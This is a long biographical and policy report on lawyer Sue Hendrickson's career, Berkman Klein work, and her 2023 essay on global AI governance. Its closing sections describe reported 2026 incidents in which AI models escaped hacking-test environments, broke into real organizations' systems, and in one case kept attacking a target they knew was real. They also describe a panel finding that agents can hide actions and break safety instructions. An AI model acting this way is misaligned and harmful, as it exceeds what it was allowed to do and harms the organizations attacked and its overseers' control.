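# Sue Hendrickson, technology lawyer and former executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center

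## Education and law practice before 2022

Susan E. (Sue) Hendrickson is an American technology lawyer, not to be confused with the fossil hunter of the same name. She joined the law firm Arnold & Porter in the early 1990s and was a partner there when Harvard University hired her. She was executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society from February 2022 to June 2023, and stayed on as a fellow. In 2024 and 2025 she led the US organization Human Rights First.

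### Harvard, Washington and Warsaw

Almost all public information about Hendrickson's life before law practice comes from one interview she gave to Harvard Law Today, the law school's news service, when she was new as executive director. She grew up outside Philadelphia and moved to Princeton, New Jersey, during high school. One of her parents was a corporate executive and the other was a social entrepreneur. She majored in sociology at Harvard College and also took many government and economics courses.

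Hendrickson wanted to work in public policy, so after college she moved to Washington and spent several years at the Urban Institute, a policy research organization. There she worked on a project about the social and economic aspects of Reagan-era policy changes, which Isabel Sawhill ran with a team of economists. Hendrickson describes the project but not her role in it. She probably provided research support, since she had only an undergraduate degree at the time.

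Living in Washington also changed her plans. She had known of the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school, as a place to train for policy work. She told Harvard Law Today that in the capital she saw how closely policy and law were connected, and how useful legal skills were for making changes in government and business. She returned to Harvard for a joint program in both subjects and finished law school in 1993. According to Harvard Law School, she was an editor of the Harvard Law Review, the school's student-run journal.

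Hendrickson spent the summer of 1990, between her time at the Kennedy School and the law school, in Poland as an assistant to the Harvard economist Jeffrey Sachs, who was advising the Polish government on its rapid change from a planned economy to a market one. Sachs took a team of students to the Ministry of Finance to help document and analyze the changes. She recalls being there as a government led by Solidarity, the trade union that had opposed communist rule, took over, but that government had taken office in September 1989, and the reforms were well under way by the summer of 1990. Nothing in her account suggests that she helped design them.

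Harvard offered little on law and technology in those years, and Hendrickson says she did not think of herself as "technology-focused" then. She still describes herself as a social scientist with a background in policy and law who learned the technical side from the engineers and business teams she worked with.

### Arnold & Porter and AOL

Hendrickson learned to use the early internet by keeping in touch with her graduate school classmates, who had spread around the world by the early 1990s. Few lawyers at the time knew how its tools worked. When a startup "which would become AOL", as she told Harvard Law Today, came to Arnold & Porter for legal services, she was the young associate (a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner) who understood the product and was excited about it. She got the work and kept it for two decades.

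AOL, short for America Online, sold dial-up connections, email and its own online content to households, and gave many Americans their first experience of being online in the 1990s. Hendrickson's description of it as a startup fits the dates only loosely. The company took the name America Online in 1991 and sold shares to the public in 1992, a year before she graduated, so it was already a small listed company by the time she could have been a full associate. She gives no year for the work. She may have first met the client during a summer job at the firm, or she may use "startup" for any young business that few people had heard of.

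Hendrickson also describes the work itself only briefly, as "many deals and intellectual property issues" that shaped how AOL's platform reached the public. A 2001 AOL contract in FindLaw's collection of corporate agreements shows what such a deal could contain, though nothing connects Hendrickson or her firm with it. AOL and a partner renewed their agreement for five years from October 1, 2001, and tied it to a second agreement, signed that July with the broadcaster CBS and the business arm of the National Football League, on who would produce, host and earn money from the league's website. AOL also kept the right to withdraw immediately if certain events occurred. A lawyer on either side had to make sure that the two contracts did not contradict each other and that the client would not have to keep paying under one after the other had ended.

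Arnold & Porter was not AOL's only law firm. The newsletter of another Washington firm, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (1999), reported that the magazine American Lawyer had listed Wilmer as AOL's outside counsel in a survey of who did the legal work for fifty leading new-economy companies. This does not contradict Hendrickson, since big companies use several firms. Her further claim that the deals she worked on "laid the foundation" for today's technologies is her own estimate of work she shared with AOL's in-house lawyers and other firms, and no outside account of her share exists.

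AOL also changed greatly over those twenty years. In 2013 it paid $405 million for Adap.tv, an online video advertising platform, according to Vanguard Law Magazine, and two years later the telephone company Verizon bought AOL. A lawyer who worked for AOL from the dial-up years into that period would have moved from contracts for internet access to contracts for advertising, video and data.

### What a technology transactions lawyer does

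Technology transactions is the legal work on deals in which companies license, develop, buy or share technology and intellectual property. Lawyers in this field rarely go to court. They write contracts, which are tested years later when something goes wrong and both sides reread them.

In a hypothetical example of a common kind of deal, a drug company pays a small software company $3 million to build a machine-learning tool that predicts, from patients' genetic data, who will respond to a medicine. The drug company also provides the patient records, while the software company provides its engineers and code it wrote before the two companies met.

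The talks usually get stuck on liability. The records might leak, the tool might sort patients wrongly, or a third company might sue, claiming the code infringes its patent. The parties deal with these risks through indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses if an outsider sues) and a cap on what one party can owe the other. If a leak costs $40 million and the cap equals the $3 million fee, the drug company bears the other $37 million, so it will ask for no cap on data leaks. But an unlimited promise from a company with $5 million in the bank is worth about $5 million, so the lawyers argue about insurance, higher caps for particular risks, and who controls the security of the data.

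The two companies must also agree on who owns the result. The drug company thinks it should own what it paid for, while the software company needs to reuse its code for other customers to stay in business. Often, each side keeps what it brought, the software company keeps the improvements to its code, and the drug company gets an exclusive license for one disease. Splitting ownership equally often works badly, even though it sounds fairer, because under US patent law each co-owner may use the invention without paying the other, and generally one cannot sue an infringer unless the other joins the suit.

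Data is harder still, because the law gives no one a general ownership right in facts. The parties therefore have to settle most questions in the contract, such as whether the software company may use the patient records only for this tool or also to improve its other products. The company can delete the records when the deal ends, but their effect on the trained model remains. The drug company cannot grant more rights than the patients' consent and privacy law allow.

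Hendrickson told Harvard Law Today that the hardest things to negotiate were how to allocate liability, along with intellectual property, data rights, safety and privacy. Her example for liability was the debate over Section 230, the part of the 1996 Communications Decency Act that shields online services from liability for most of what their users post. A contract can't change Section 230, but the law affects what companies negotiate, because a platform already protected against claims by its users' victims has less risk to bargain over with its business partners. AOL was one of the companies that tested the limits of this protection. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's newsletter *WCP* (2001), which called AOL a client of the firm, noted a Florida Supreme Court ruling that the act protected an internet provider such as AOL from liability for illegal dealings on its service.

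Lawyers also have to draft the price terms, because nobody knows at signing whether the technology will work. In the legal directory Chambers, another firm describes a genome editing company's partnership, worth up to $1.6 billion, with $105 million, or under 7 percent, paid up front. The rest depends on later events, which the lawyers have to define so tightly that the two sides cannot disagree about whether one has happened.

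### Running two practices

By the time she left Arnold & Porter, Hendrickson co-headed its technology transactions group and its life sciences transactions group, which covered drugs, medical devices and biotechnology. According to a profile by BTI Consulting Group, which surveys corporate legal departments about the law firms they use, she had 25 years of experience, including work on licenses, research collaborations, strategic investments, manufacturing and distribution agreements, acquisitions and joint ventures. Her clients ranged from startups to Fortune 100 companies and included investors and nonprofits. She also advised on trade secrets, confidentiality and social media.

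The two practices fit together because biotechnology and software companies both own little besides patents, know-how and data, and both grow by licensing these to larger companies. Hendrickson says the technologies she worked on included social media platforms, AI, connected devices (the "internet of things"), autonomous vehicles and genomics. She says the recurring problem was that each arrived before the legal rules for it had settled. The rules of the physical world sometimes carried over well, but they often left gaps that the parties had to fill by contract.

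Arnold & Porter's list of life sciences deals shows the scale of the firm's work in the field. The firm represented Spirogen in its sale to MedImmune for $200 million, plus up to $240 million if the business met agreed milestones, and at the same time helped negotiate a collaboration between the two companies. It also represented Bayer in selling the rights outside the United States and Canada to a drug that reduces fat under the chin. Bayer received shares in the buyer, a promissory note and later payments tied to sales milestones. The firm credits no individual lawyers for these deals, and it is unknown whether Hendrickson worked on them.

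Hendrickson's part in any particular transaction remains undocumented. Harvard, BTI and Human Rights First all describe the types of work she did, but AOL is the only client from her law practice named in any published account of her career. Confidentiality explains much of the lack of detail. Listed companies must file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and these filings sometimes name outside counsel in the clause on where to send notices, so some may well contain evidence of her work. A later entry for Arnold & Porter in the Legal 500 directory gives a fair idea of the breadth of the firm's technology practice, though not of her own cases. It describes the group under two other co-heads, with projects in cars, aviation, digital health, energy, financial technology and hotels.

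### Honors

Hendrickson's rankings are better documented than her deals, and they come from outside the firm even where the firm announced them. The most specific is in the 2019 edition of Best Lawyers, which named her "Lawyer of the Year" for technology law in Washington. Arnold & Porter (2018) reported that 103 of its lawyers appeared in that edition and that nine won the title in their field and city. Best Lawyers bases its rankings on votes by lawyers in the same area of practice.

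In 2019, IP Stars, a guide from the magazine Managing Intellectual Property, ranked Hendrickson for patent and trademark work in Washington, based on feedback from peers and clients, according to Arnold & Porter (2019). A second notice from Arnold & Porter (2019) listed her among twelve of its lawyers in that year's IAM Patent 1000, a guide to patent professionals. The guide's 2021 edition included her again, for transactions in the Washington area (Arnold & Porter, 2021). Only four of the firm's seventeen lawyers in that edition were listed for transactions; most of the others were litigators.

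BTI Consulting Group lists Hendrickson as a "Super All Star" on its *Life Sciences* web page, which is dated February 2022 and gives no award year. Clients alone determine the award. According to *BTI Client Service All-Stars 2020* (2020), general counsel name lawyers without prompting, and lawyers cannot nominate themselves or pay to be included. The "Super" label goes to those named by more than one client, and nine of 475 lawyers received it in 2020. Hendrickson was not among the nine Arnold & Porter lawyers in that edition, so her award is from another year. The anonymous client comments on her profile are warm, as expected from clients who volunteered her name. One called her ability to listen "outstanding".

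*Susan E. Hendrickson*, the biography that Human Rights First published while she led the organization, lists two more honors without dates: Leading Lawyers in America for technology law, and the Top 250 Women in IP. The Top 250 list, also produced by Managing Intellectual Property, covered only practitioners in the United States until 2016, when its researchers opened it to the whole world (Ruther, 2016, *The leading women in intellectual property*). The year of that honor matters because a place on the list was harder to win after the change.

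Together, the awards are good evidence that other lawyers and several clients thought highly of her in the last years of her practice. They don't show what was in any deal or what she thought about technology policy, which the judges were not asked to assess.

### Early board work

While practicing law, Hendrickson sat on the boards of nonprofits including Human Rights First and KID Museum, an educational workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, where children up to about the eighth grade learn by making things. KID Museum opened in a public library in 2014 and has since served about 300,000 children, teachers and other visitors, according to its page *Meet the people committed to remaking education*. An earlier version of that page also listed Hendrickson on the museum's council of corporate supporters, with Arnold & Porter as her affiliation, so she was connected to the museum partly through the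 firm. She was still on the museum's board in 2026.

Her connection with Women in Bio is closer to her life sciences work. The group began in 2002 to help women in the Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia area build bioscience businesses, and it now has chapters across North America and more than 4,000 members. Harvard Law School called Hendrickson a "Founding Board Member", but Women In Bio's *About Us* lists only Cynthia Hu, Robbie Melton, Anne Mathias and Elizabeth Grey as founders. Hendrickson should therefore not be counted as a founder, though she could still have been on the first board, since new organizations often recruit board members from outside the founding group.

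## Executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, 2022 to 2023

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society (BKC), which hired Hendrickson away from Arnold & Porter, studies the internet, digital technology and society at Harvard University. Charles Nesson, a law professor, and Jonathan Zittrain founded it at Harvard Law School. Zittrain dates the founding to 1996 in *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, a center report for 2024 and 2025. Older Harvard publications give 1997, the year of the gift from Jack and Lillian Berkman that led to the center's original name. People at the center helped start Creative Commons, whose standard licenses let authors share their work freely, and Lumen, a database of requests to remove material from the internet.

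In 2008 Harvard turned the law school's center into a university-wide one so that it could draw on professors from other fields. Its offices and its free legal clinic stayed at the law school, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard elevates study of technology and society*. Michael R. Klein, a graduate of the law school, gave $15 million in 2016, and the center added his name to the Berkmans'. His gift was the largest from an individual in the law school's fundraising campaign up to then, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Michael R. Klein gift supports cyberspace exploration and study*.

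### Who runs the center

According to an announcement from before the Berkman Center was renamed, its board of directors, mostly Harvard professors, shapes the overall vision and decides the major questions of money, research, personnel and governance. The executive director leads the work of carrying out the board's decisions. Some of the professors, including Zittrain, are also faculty directors and share responsibility for the center's academic direction.

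A managing director ranks below the executive director and handles operations. The heads of administration, communications, technology and community engagement report to the managing director, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Hiring* (2023). *Managing Director*, a later advertisement by the center, describes the post as "chief operating and administrative officer".

The executive director therefore has less control than the title suggests, and even a large project can bypass the executive director. When the center looked for someone to run its new social media institute, that person was to report to Zittrain and coordinate with the computer scientist James Mickens, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Opportunity* (2021). The center had no permanent executive director at the time, which may partly explain the arrangement, but the two professors stayed in charge of the institute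 after Hendrickson arrived.

In *Announcing our search for a new Executive Director* (2021), the Berkman Klein Center said it hoped for a "discreet facilitator" and problem solver with technical savvy who could win the trust of academics, staff, entrepreneurs, policymakers and donors, and lead the center "to its next form". It also wanted help keeping up with the faster pace of internet research, but did not ask candidates for a record of research or publications. In practice, such a director can find partners, bring people together, help raise money and speak for the center in public, but needs the professors' agreement to change what the center studies.

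### The appointment

The position opened when Urs Gasser left for a professorship at the Technical University of Munich after twelve years as executive director. He had first come to the center in 2002 as a teaching assistant and later returned as a fellow, as he recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic* (2021). His colleagues praised his research on young people and digital media. He also played a leading role on the board, so he helped make the decisions he carried out as executive director. Gasser kept his board seat after leaving, and the announcements of Hendrickson's appointment don't mention one for her.

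Elisabeth Sylvan, managing director since July 2019, led the center from Gasser's departure in the summer of 2021 until Hendrickson began in February 2022. Harvard had announced Hendrickson's appointment in December 2021.

Unlike Gasser, Hendrickson was a practicing lawyer from outside the university who had spent three decades on deals. In Harvard Law School's announcement, professors presented this background as her appeal. Zittrain called her an "innovative practitioner and counselor" in areas the center cared about and said she was arriving at a "fraught moment" for the study of the digital world. Mickens thought her experience managing complex teams and large projects would help with misinformation, content moderation and data privacy legislation. Ruth Okediji, a law professor and faculty director, valued her record of "forging agreements" on difficult intellectual property questions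 across industries and countries.

All three professors spoke of her practical skill, and none mentioned a theory, book or research program that she would bring. Those details are more useful than the warmth of their statements, since universities usually praise new hires. They already had plenty of scholars and seem to have wanted someone who could get companies, governments and researchers to work together, much as she had helped the two sides of a contract reach agreement.

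### Her reasons and her agenda

Hendrickson explained the move in her early 2022 interview with Harvard Law Today. She said that in the 1990s she and the people she worked with believed their technologies were changing the world "largely for good". By the time she took the Harvard job, she was waking up at night worrying about the side effects. She listed misinformation, disinformation, surveillance, manipulation, extremism, threats to democracy, the breakup of the internet into separate national or regional networks, biased algorithms and the health of young people.

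Most of these are harms that people associated with social media at the time. The list, made months before ChatGPT was released, does not include generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), though AI comes up elsewhere in the interview.

She also called herself "truly an optimist about tech" and "a bit of a technology junkie", citing the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, remote work and learning, new uses of AI, and her Peloton exercise bike. She wanted innovation to continue while people dealt with its unintended consequences, and she did not propose slowing it down or banning anything. This position is common among technology lawyers, whose clients usually want to launch a product and need help with the risks. It doesn't address what to do when a risk can't be reduced enough, and the interviewer did not ask her about that.

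Hendrickson said she wanted Harvard as a platform for bringing together people from different fields, countries and sectors. She thought academia was one part of the solution and that industry, government and civil society had to supply the rest. She believed her years of advising companies, nonprofits, universities and governments had shown her how each saw the problems. She did not say what should happen when their interests conflict. For example, an online platform that earns money from attention and a group that campaigns against addictive design may still disagree even if they understand each other.

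Besides social media, Hendrickson's stated agenda for the center included AI, ethics and digital governance; the links between technology, democracy, human rights and conflict; social justice; and new models of data governance, distributed governance and digital education. Much of this continued existing work. When the center advertised the post in July 2021, it listed social media, public policy for AI, misinformation and educational programs as its current work, and Hendrickson spoke of "continuing" the work on AI. The emphasis on human rights and conflict was more her own. She had been on the board of Human Rights First for years, and during the interview she was thinking about Russia's war in Ukraine, which reminded her of the democratic hopes of her summer in Poland.

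### The institute she inherited

In the interview, she spoke most about the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year "pop-up" research program at the center. It began in 2021 under Mickens and Zittrain, before Harvard hired her. It covered misinformation, privacy breaches, harassment and platforms' rules on what users may post. Mickens, who had worked at Microsoft Research, wanted engineers to work directly on repairing social media alongside the academics who studied it.

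Hendrickson liked the deadline, arguing that a limited term forces people to work faster on urgent problems while leaving time for serious scholarship. She hoped to set up similar short-lived programs on other technologies. The center opened an Applied Social Media Lab in 2023, but Mickens and Zittrain directed it as well, and the center did not credit it to her when she stepped down.

The institute had just chosen its first visiting scholars when she gave the interview. By the time of the 2024–2025 report, 23 tenured or tenure-track professors had come through that program, and the institute was still hosting scholars beyond its planned three years. Part of the institute's growth happened during her term. Her documented role was to support it and speak for it in public.

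### A consultation for the US government

In June 2023, the Berkman Klein Center listed three examples of her work as executive director in *Berkman Klein’s Sue Hendrickson Becomes First Global Technology Governance Fellow*. The earliest was a symposium on "Ethical and Rights-Respecting Technology", which she "worked with partners" from companies, government and civic groups to convene. This was almost certainly the consultation of nearly the same name held at Harvard Law School and online on June 23, 2022, four months after she started.

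The meeting came about because the Biden administration had promised a year earlier to update the National Action Plan on Responsible Business Conduct, which sets out how the US government will encourage companies to respect human rights. The center hosted the meeting with two other Harvard centers, one for human rights policy and one for ethics, and with the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Dozens of experts met government officials there, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Recommendations for the U.S. National Action Plan on Responsible Business Conduct* (2022).

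The first of two sessions dealt with privacy, transparency and accountability. Participants discussed how companies could collect and store sensitive data more safely, and how to keep others from misusing data about human rights defenders. In the second session, on equity and corporate governance, they discussed what the government could do to give researchers better access to companies' data. Giving researchers more access is in tension with protecting privacy, because the data that outsiders need to hold a platform to account often contains its users' private information.

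The Datasphere Initiative's *Consultation on Ethical and Rights-Respecting Technology* (2022) lists twelve speakers, and Hendrickson is not among them. That fits the center's wording, since the person who arranges a meeting often leaves the speaking to others. But her three partner organizations must have done a good share of the arranging, and planning could have begun before she took office.

The organizers published a summary and detailed recommendations based on the discussion and later interviews with participants. The administration released its plan on March 20, 2024, according to CSIS's *Updates on the Release of the U.S. National Action Plan*. The U.S. Government's *National Action Plan on Responsible Business Conduct* (2024) has a section of commitments on technology, but the government would probably have covered technology without the Harvard meeting. Crediting the meeting with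 any of these commitments would require matching them to particular recommendations.

### The French child protection lab and the Christchurch Call

The center's second example is the "Laboratory for Online Child Protection", whose launch Hendrickson "supported" in collaboration with President Emmanuel Macron of France and technology leaders. The French government calls it the Children Online Protection Lab. It grew out of an international appeal for children's rights online that Macron, the UN children's agency UNICEF and others launched in November 2021, before Harvard announced her appointment.

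Macron opened the lab a year later, on November 10, 2022, with a meeting at the Élysée Palace. Google, Meta, Snapchat, Twitter, TikTok, Microsoft and four nonprofits took part, according to *Strengthening the protection of minors online* (2022) by Point de Contact, one of the four nonprofits. Point de Contact did not mention a university, but it named only some of those present.

The lab's founders modeled it on the Christchurch Call, named after the New Zealand city where a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in March 2019. He livestreamed the attack, and copies of the video spread faster than the platforms could remove them. Two months later, Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and Macron brought governments and technology companies together in Paris to commit to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online. The governments promised to enforce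 their laws against it and address the causes of extremism. The companies promised to prevent uploads of such content, remove what got through, and examine whether their recommendation systems were spreading it. The commitments are voluntary, and no one can fine a member for breaking them. Supporters think so many joined because of this, while skeptics can reply that companies find it easy to join something with no penalties.

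The child protection lab works in a similar way. Under the charter in the Paris Peace Forum's *Children Online Protection Lab*, members help choose and evaluate experiments in online child safety, and sponsor some with money or expertise. They agree to take "appropriate consideration" of the results, a mild obligation. The experiments may concern age limits, harassment, digital literacy, support for parents, or moderation, so the lab covers more than detecting and preventing child abuse, which is how the center described its work.

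*The Children Online Protection Lab* (2024), a page by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, confirms that Hendrickson took part in the lab. It names her, with her Berkman Klein affiliation, as an example of who fills the one academic seat on the lab's fifteen-seat executive committee. Seven of the other seats are for governments and a Korean standards body, three for companies, three for civil society, and one for the secretariat. Hendrickson was a fellow by the time the ministry published the page in February 2024, so her part in the lab had outlasted her time as executive director.

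Results have come slowly, and almost three years after the launch, the lab's clearest achievement was setting itself up as an organization. It spent its first year finding supporters, working out its governance and starting its first trials. In early 2024 it asked members for ideas and resources, and the United Kingdom and the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children joined. Safe Online (2025), the fund that serves as the lab's secretariat, obtained French government money for it during 2024, but in July 2025 still described the lab as "poised to" explore, promote and implement solutions.

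### OpenAI and Khan Academy

The third example, which the center described in a single sentence, is the most directly about AI. "As ChatGPT was launching", at the end of November 2022, Hendrickson worked with its maker, OpenAI, and with Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online. They examined how generative AI would affect how students learn and teachers teach.

Many schools first heard of the technology that winter, when students began handing in essays written by ChatGPT. Khan Academy was among the first educational organizations to use GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, and in March 2023 it introduced Khanmigo, a tutoring program built on the model. The center did not connect Hendrickson with Khanmigo, and "worked with" could mean anything from a few conversations to a regular research project.

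Of the three examples, this one looks most likely to have started in her term, because the product that prompted it was new. But others at the center did related work, including Sylvan, who led several of its AI policy initiatives with a focus on education and young people. Because it is unclear who first contacted OpenAI or Khan Academy, it is safer to call Hendrickson a participant in this work than its founder.

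### New fellows in 2023

Two well-known fellows joined or agreed to join the center in Hendrickson's last six months as executive director. In January 2023 the center announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who had directed Twitter's work on the ethics and accountability of machine learning, had become its Responsible AI Fellow. Hendrickson later planned work with Chowdhury on the technical oversight of AI.

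In April, three months after Ardern resigned as prime minister, the Berkman Klein Center named her its first Knight Tech Governance Leadership Fellow, for a term from August 2023 to August 2024. Harvard Kennedy School gave her two more fellowships on the same day. She planned to continue the Christchurch Call, which by then included more than 120 governments, online services and civil society groups, and to study how to protect people from harm by algorithms as generative AI spread.

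In the announcement, Hendrickson praised Ardern for "accelerating political will" and for engaging the people who design and deploy technology, and said she looked forward to working with her on the Call. The center did not say who had recruited Ardern. Ardern said she was glad to be "formally" working with the center, which had already been an "incredibly important partner" as she and others developed the Call, so the relationship predated the fellowship and possibly Hendrickson's time at Harvard. Hendrickson and Ardern had also both worked with Macron's government on the child protection lab's model of cooperation or on the original version of it.

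When Ardern's fellowship began in August, Sylvan was running the center again, and Hendrickson was a fellow there herself.

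## Her 2023 case for global AI governance

In June 2023, her last month as executive director, Hendrickson and Rumman Chowdhury published *Artificial intelligence doesn’t have to be inhumane* in The Hill, a Washington political news outlet. It is the only piece in which Hendrickson argues at length about AI, and its tone is darker than that of her 2022 interview, in which she called herself an optimist about technology. Nothing shows who wrote which part, so this report attributes its claims to both.

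### The argument

Chowdhury and Hendrickson begin by rejecting the warnings of "AI doomers", their term for people who fear mass extinction, AI that sets off nuclear weapons, or villains planning disasters. The only reason they give is that "life isn't a movie." Their own worst case is a "technocentric" world, where people pursue AI growth and optimization so blindly that human flourishing comes second.

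In that world everyone is always online and looks productive, yet nobody can say where the hours went. Devices chirp politely to correct people or prompt them to start the next task. Software tracks people's movements and assesses whether they drive safely, walk enough, deserve a job or cheat in an exam. According to the essay, the underlying belief is that humanity is flawed and technology will save it.

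The authors argue that much of this is already happening. They cite the US surgeon general's warning that social media poses a "meaningful risk of harm" to young people, and a survey result that 54 percent of teenagers would find social media hard to give up. They describe workers who urinate in bottles because monitoring software leaves them no time for the bathroom, and Army veterans dismissed by automated email. Content moderators in the Philippines, India and Africa earn less than $2 an hour to remove disturbing material, work that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. The authors add that designers, copywriters and programmers have begun to lose their jobs to AI.

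The moderators are the strongest of these examples, because companies need their work to run AI products and the users who benefit never see them. The essay gives no numbers for the layoffs, and teenagers' difficulty quitting social media doesn't show that it harms them.

The essay's central idea is "moral outsourcing", a term Chowdhury had used for several years. It means speaking of AI as the agent that does good or harm, which hides the people who build and deploy it. Someone who says "the algorithm fired him" leaves out the managers who bought the software, set its targets and decided no human would check the result. Chowdhury and Hendrickson find the same mistake in predictions that AI will destroy us or save us. Their own essay also makes it, when it describes surveillance software catching people somewhere "it doesn't think we should be".

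They also reject "technoexceptionalism", the belief that AI's problems are unprecedented and that only its builders can say how to govern it. They argue that most technologists are poorly prepared for the ethical questions, and therefore propose an independent global body to "identify and address" problems in AI models, working alongside companies, researchers, governments and civil society. Its mission would be human flourishing. They admit that this sounds "vague, nebulous and far-fetched", but argue that the AI companies' goal of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is just as far-fetched.

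### Present harms and loss of control

The essay doesn't name the doomers, but the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, had published that year's best-known warning on May 30. The group stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Chowdhury and Hendrickson soon made a similar argument.

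The people behind the warning thought AI's current harms and future risks could be addressed together. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address "the negative impacts of AI that are already being felt across the world" and said people also needed "the foresight to anticipate the risks" of more advanced systems. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, wanted "a regulatory framework addressing all the AI harms and risks", with human rights at its core. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan also argued for discussing both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

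The two concerns can both be true. A company can underpay its moderators and also build a system it can't control. But the concerns compete for money and politicians' time, and they sometimes call for different rules. Licensing the most powerful models wouldn't help a warehouse worker, and a ban on automated firing wouldn't keep an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) inside its test environment. Outside audits and a duty to report serious incidents could help with both.

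Anyone who wants to put present harms first therefore needs to argue that extinction is very unlikely, or that fixing today's problems would also prevent it. The essay in The Hill makes neither argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would run into many physical limits, and that work on concrete problems gives researchers several chances to reduce the larger danger.

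Bengio showed what a full answer would have to cover by breaking the danger into four questions, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- How likely is it that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford?
- If so, how likely is it that someone will order it to do something catastrophic?
- How likely is it that someone will instead set it up so badly that it pursues dangerous goals of its own?
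- How likely is it that existing defenses will hold?

Suppose the answers are 50, 20, 20 and 50 percent. The chance that at least one of the two middle events happens is 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), so the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.5, or 9 percent. Those numbers are made up, and a skeptic can use much lower ones, but has to say which ones and why, which a remark about movies doesn't do.

### What the proposed body could do

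The essay doesn't specify the powers, budget or members of its global body. A short opinion piece can't contain a charter, but without these details readers can't tell what kind of body it would be. It would need experts and access to companies' systems to identify problems. To "address" them, it would need the power to make companies change, or governments willing to act on its advice. If it relied on the companies for money as well as access, it would struggle to stay independent of them.

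The examples also fit the remedy poorly, because the United States could pass laws on automated firing, bathroom breaks and the design of social media without any global body. The moderators' pay is an exception, because the company and the workers are often in different countries. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke describes a similar problem with cancer detection software that was developed with data from rich countries and misdiagnoses patients elsewhere. A global body makes the most sense for cases like these, where the people harmed cannot vote in the country that could regulate the company.

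Two scholars expressed doubts about global AI governance that same month in an interview for Hendrix's *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Michael Veale, who works on law and computing, was not sure an international agency could be detailed enough, because safety depends on how people use AI in ordinary organizations. Robert Gorwa, who studies global regulation, warned that international frameworks can serve to hold off national laws. Neither discussed the essay, but Gorwa's warning applies to it, since companies can easily welcome a body that has no power over them.

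Other proposals from the time were more specific. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders suggested a body for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Such a body would have a clear power to inspect, but it would cover only the most capable systems and would not help the moderators.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published nine months after the essay, divides the work among several institutions. They would assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries and protect collective security. Some would admit every state and others only like-minded ones, and some would include companies and civil society groups as formal members. Because treaties take years, most would start with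 voluntary commitments, some of which might later become binding law. Carnegie thought the problems were too varied and the major powers too divided for a single body to do all this. Its plan has weaknesses too, since overlapping institutions leave gaps and let governments choose the one they like best, but it does specify who would belong to each institution and what each would do.

### The UN panel and the 2026 incidents

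The UN has since created a body that can do the "identify" half of the essay's proposal. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish their findings without UN approval. There is no evidence that the essay influenced this decision. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments about a danger but not what to do about it. Governments debate the findings at a separate yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

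The panel's first report suggests that one institution can deal with both present harms and loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven subjects, including the economy, human rights and "individual flourishing", and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, who made a point close to the essay's at the launch. She said that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

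Three weeks later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were taking a test of hacking skills and had gone looking for the answers. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The instructions told the models they had no internet connection, but someone had left one open by mistake. One older model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

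The Anthropic incidents support what Chowdhury and Hendrickson wrote about moral outsourcing. People had made the decisions that mattered, although the headline on ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) ended "on their own". Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards for the test, and neither the company nor its testing partner had checked the connection or read the logs closely enough. Anthropic found no sign that a model had pursued its own goal and thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend).

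The OpenAI incident fits the essay less well. OpenAI is still responsible, since its staff built the models and ran the test without the usual safeguards. But the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) blamed neglected security basics, and also found a more serious problem: current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Preventing a repeat therefore requires studying how the models behave as well as what the company decided, a need the essay overlooks when it claims that the worst case "isn't about AI at all".

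The incident also weakens the essay's opening. An AI system has now acted against its makers' wishes outside the movies, though the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and a break-in at one company is very far from extinction. Artificial general intelligence also looks much less far-fetched than in 2023, now that models can find unknown flaws and combine them to get through two companies' defenses.

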